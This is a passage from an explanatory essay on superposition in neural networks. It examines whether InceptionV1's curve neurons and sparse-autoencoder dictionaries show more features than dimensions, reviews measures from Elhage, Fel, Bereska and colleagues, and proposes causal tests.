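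Elhage and colleagues also state the condition using a matrix W that has one column for each feature's direction, so that WᵀW lists the dot products between all pairs of directions. The layer exhibits superposition if WᵀW has no inverse. For the two features above, WᵀW is the identity matrix, which has an inverse. If the third feature lies along the first neuron's axis, the determinant of WᵀW is zero, so it has no inverse. Weighted sums of the two neurons then can't recover all three strengths in every combination.

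Gorton's results all concern how features relate to neurons. Gorton attributes polysemantic neurons to superposition but does not compare the number of features with the number of dimensions.

### When a network gains from superposition

The toy model that Elhage and colleagues studied takes a list x of feature strengths, compresses it to a shorter list h, and tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

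x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is absent with probability S and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on more important features. Without the ReLU, representing more features than the model has dimensions never helps, because the interference adds more error than representing the extra feature removes. With the ReLU, whether it helps depends on how rare the features are. The table shows the results for five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. The last column is calculated from the probabilities.

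| How often each feature is absent | What the model learns | Samples with two or more features present |
|---|---|---|
| never | two features at right angles, three ignored | 100% |
| 80% | four features in two opposite pairs, one ignored | 26% |
| 90% | all five features, as a pentagon | 8% |

The curve neuron 3b:379 is inactive in 89% of cases, which is close to the sparsity at which the toy model represents all five features.

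The comparison is rough, partly because most of those firings are weak. If the neuron's activations exactly follow an exponential distribution, only about one patch in 180 excites it to more than three times its average firing strength. Clear curves therefore appear in far fewer than the 11% of patches that make the neuron fire, so superposition would cause less interference. But the toy features occur independently, whereas neighbouring curve neurons fire together on the same curve. Mixed3b also has far more than five features to represent. If all its 480 neurons fired as often as 3b:379, about 53 would be active at each position, and even small interference between pairs would add up.

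The neurons of mixed3b can't output negative values, so two patterns of activity in that layer can't point in opposite directions the way paired features do in the toy model. Features that share neurons in mixed3b interfere by raising each other's readings, as the two curves of a double curve neuron do. The toy model limits small errors of this kind with a negative bias, which cuts off weak readings, and lengthens the feature directions to compensate for the bias.

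Curves are thus rare enough for superposition to be feasible, provided that the network can keep the interference small. The network may still not use superposition, because a layer with fewer useful features than neurons doesn't need it.

### Counting the dimensions of the curve family

Each Fourier mode takes up its own plane, so the modes can be used to count the dimensions the curves need. The first three modes account for 89% of the variance in the curve block of Fel and colleagues and need six dimensions, and the average response may need a seventh. Adding the fourth mode raises the share to 96% and the total to nine, including the one for the average response. The ten curve neurons of mixed3b are separate axes, so they can supply nine dimensions even though their preferred orientations are unevenly spaced. The block may come from another layer, but having ten axes for nine dimensions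 leaves some room for error.

Six dimensions are enough for a curve feature at any orientation. To build one that prefers θ₀, an encoder can combine the three modes with equal strength:

f(θ) = ReLU(cos(θ − θ₀) + cos 2(θ − θ₀) + cos 3(θ − θ₀))

This feature peaks at θ₀, drops to half its maximum about 28 degrees away and reaches zero at 45 degrees. Beyond that it is inactive, apart from small bumps of about 2% of the maximum. The third mode is weaker than the first, so the encoder has to weight it about 2.2 times as heavily, which amplifies noise by the same factor. A dictionary could contain ten or a hundred such features without needing more than six dimensions.

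The features in the gaps are therefore good evidence that a feature need not correspond to a single neuron. They also show that a neuron can contribute to several features, though only to closely related ones, as in the two-neuron example. They do not show that the layer has more features than dimensions, since even thirty curve features would be far fewer than the 96 neurons in the 5×5 branch.

One could reply that each orientation is a feature in its own right. In that case, twenty curve features in a ten-dimensional space meet the matrix condition for superposition, however many unused dimensions the rest of the layer has. Elhage and colleagues have a measure that gives the same verdict. It calculates what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself:

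Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1, and each feature in a regular pentagon scores 2/5. Elhage and colleagues count every score between 0 and 1 as superposition.

Suppose that many neurons with Gaussian tuning curves 30 degrees wide cover the circle evenly. Twenty evenly spaced curve features then have a dimensionality of about 0.24 each, or 4.8 in total. The total is the same for ten features at 0.48 each or forty at 0.12 each, so adding orientations only divides the same space more finely.

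The five features in the pentagon also share a fixed space, but they are separate variables that can occur in any combination. A smooth curve at one position has only one orientation, so the layer needs to record roughly one strength and one angle rather than twenty independent strengths. The reply holds only if the network itself uses the orientations as separate features, and the activations don't show whether it does.

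### The case for superposition

The better evidence for superposition comes from neurons that respond to unrelated stimuli, such as neuron 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cat faces and car fronts. Olah and colleagues described the most suggestive case, the car neuron of mixed4c, where the network separated cars from dogs and then mixed them again in the next layer.

Both examples come from layers well after early vision. The best candidate within early vision is conv2d1/n/44, which combines brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. The double curve neuron 359 is weaker evidence because both of its stimuli are curves.

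None of these cases includes a count of the layer's features. A layer can mix cars and dogs across its neurons and still have no more features than neurons, as in the example of two features at right angles. To confirm that mixing saves neurons, as Olah and colleagues proposed, one would have to show that the layer has more features than it could hold without mixing.

The number of entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is evidence of superposition only if enough of them are distinct, matter to the network's computation and don't just tile a few manifolds. Gorton's autoencoder for the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 768 entries for 96 neurons, but Gorton chose that width. An expansion factor of sixteen instead of eight would have given 1,536 entries without changing anything in InceptionV1.

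Autoencoder entries can fail to be distinct in several ways. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* describes an autoencoder for a language model, Gemma 2, in which some active entries were almost parallel to their nearest neighbours. Each of those neighbours was dead, so the pairs were leftovers of training. An autoencoder also needs two entries for a quantity that varies in both directions from its average, because strengths cannot be negative. The branch's 96 dimensions could therefore occupy 192 entries without any superposition.

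However, seven eighths of the 768 entries would have to be duplicates, tiles or leftovers for the count to fall to 96. This margin makes superposition in the branch plausible, but Gorton does not report how many entries are active or how many remain after merging similar ones.

The 32 channels that carry all input from mixed3a to the 5×5 branch may be a better place to look for superposition. Like the toy model, they compress their input into fewer dimensions. If the branch needs more than 32 separate quantities from mixed3a, the channels have to hold them in superposition. Curves and lines alone would not require this. By the same Fourier count, early curves need about six dimensions and lines about four, since a line repeats after 180 degrees and so uses only the even modes. Whether superposition is necessary depends on how much else the branch's 96 neurons, including the boundary neurons,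 need from mixed3a. An autoencoder trained on the 32 channels would be a useful start, provided that someone then checked which of its features the branch uses.

### Manifolds in superposition

If many dictionary entries turn out to be tiles, superposition remains possible, but the count has to change. Bhalla and colleagues define it for manifolds by adding up the dimensions of the subspaces that contain them. If manifold i needs kᵢ dimensions and the layer has d, the manifolds are in superposition when

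Σ kᵢ > d

If every manifold needed six dimensions, as the curve loop roughly does, mixed3b could hold at most 80 of them without any sharing directions, and the 5×5 branch could hold at most 16.

Suppose a layer with three neurons represents curve orientation and colour hue as two loops. Ignoring the ReLU, a curve of orientation θ produces (cos θ, sin θ, 0) and a colour of hue φ produces (cos φ, 0, sin φ). Each loop needs two dimensions, but the layer has only three, so the loops' planes share the first axis. A curve at 0 degrees produces the same vector as a colour with a hue of 0 degrees, so the layer cannot distinguish them. A curve at 60 degrees produces a false colour reading of half strength, and a curve at 90 degrees produces none. Interference between manifolds can therefore depend on where the stimulus lies on each one, whereas the overlap between two single directions is fixed.

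Overlap of this kind does not necessarily prevent a method from finding the manifolds. Fel and colleagues tested their featurizers on 128 artificial shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Half of the shapes were curved and needed at least two dimensions each, so the full set needed at least 192. With only four shapes in each sample, the blocks still reconstructed each one well.

But counting blocks in a real network raises the same problem as counting dictionary entries. For DINOv3, Fel and colleagues tried between 4,096 and 32,768 blocks on a layer with 768 dimensions. Even the smallest dictionary would imply superposition if every block were a real feature, but the researchers chose that number too. To determine whether mixed3b uses superposition, someone would have to identify the manifolds the network uses and add up their dimensions.

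### Controls and a measurement in convolutional networks

One control is to train an autoencoder on a network with random weights. Thomas Heap and colleagues did this with transformers in their 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The features scored similarly to those from trained transformers on an automatic test of interpretability. This may be because a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. Whatever the reason, finding many interpretable features does not show that training produced them.

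Their result covers language models, and Gorton reports no such control for InceptionV1. Random weights are unlikely to produce a clean family of curve neurons, judging by the AlexNet units that Pospisil and colleagues tested. The control would be more useful for interpreting the size of the dictionary. If an autoencoder trained on a copy of the branch with random weights also used all 768 of its entries, the eightfold width would be even weaker evidence about what InceptionV1 learned.

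Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure superposition directly, including in convolutional networks. They train an autoencoder and calculate each entry's share pᵢ of the total activation over many samples. From these shares they obtain the number of effective features F, which they divide by the number of neurons N:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

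ψ = F / N

Four equally active entries give F = 4. Three entries with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give F = 2.83 rather than 3, because uneven activity lowers F. Bereska and colleagues call a layer superposed when ψ is greater than 1.

Researchers first tested the measure on 100 toy models that each represented 20 features with five neurons. Values calculated from autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with values calculated from the toy models' own weights. The researchers also varied the dictionary size for small networks with 64 hidden neurons. With a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1, the feature count F levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising. This suggests that enlarging the dictionary until the count stops changing could keep the result from depending on the chosen width. The approach would help with mixed3b only if researchers also found a suitable penalty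 for that layer.

The measure also distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. Dropout, which silences random neurons during training, can make neurons more polysemantic because the network stores each feature redundantly across several of them. Yet in small networks, dropout reduced F by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the redundant copies use capacity that other features could have used.

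Their convolutional networks included small ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs. They tested whether adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, reduces superposition. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that interference between features makes networks easier to fool in this way. With adversarial training, F rose to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. In ResNet-18, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones.

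For the convolutional networks, the paper reports changes relative to ordinary training but not whether ψ exceeds 1. F can't exceed the number of dictionary entries, and these dictionaries had four entries per channel, so a layer where F quadrupled must have had no more effective features than channels under ordinary training. By this measure, at least one late layer of the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 had little or no superposition.

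That layer could still meet Elhage and colleagues' definition, which counts rare features in full. Bereska and colleagues note that a network that uses 1,000 features might need only 50 effective ones if most are seldom active. Tiling, by contrast, makes F too high. If curve features account for a tenth of a layer's activity and the autoencoder splits each into two equally active tiles, F rises by about 7% although the network is unchanged. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks, not as a literal count.

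### Causal tests

The drawn curves give good causal evidence about what excites the curve neurons and the features in the gaps between their orientations. But Gorton reports no experiment that removes or strengthens a curve feature and measures the effect on later layers.

Fel and colleagues describe their analysis of InceptionV1 as statistical, but they did intervene in SDXL, an image-generating network. They prompted it for a picture of a pretzel and held the block for pretzels at chosen values during four steps of generation, which produced different kinds of pretzel image. This shows that moving within a block can control a network's output, but it provides little evidence about whether mixed4a uses a curve block, or the curve features, in mixed3b.

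The equivalent experiment on curves would replace the activations for a curve at one orientation with those for a curve at an orientation in a gap, and leave the rest of the layer unchanged. If the circle neurons of mixed4a then responded as they do to a real curve at the new orientation, that would show that the network uses the loop. Testing whether a gap feature has a role beyond its two neighbouring neurons would also require the comparison that holds the total change in those neurons fixed.

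Neither experiment would test superposition, which predicts interference between unrelated features. Researchers could add the direction of a fur or colour feature to the activations at a position without a curve and check whether the circle neurons respond as if a faint curve were present. Later weights can cancel all such interference if the layer has at least as many dimensions as features, but not if it has fewer, although a ReLU may hide small errors. The test would need many pairs of features, because interference could be small for curves and larger for less important features.

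Another approach is to retrain InceptionV1 several times with twice as many channels in mixed3b. This suits the definition of a feature that Elhage and colleagues prefer, which is based on the neurons of a larger network. If the original network was short of dimensions, neurons such as 359 should tend to be replaced by cleaner ones. The wider networks would probably also have more curve neurons. If these appeared at the same orientations in every run, that would be evidence for separate features rather than a continuous loop.
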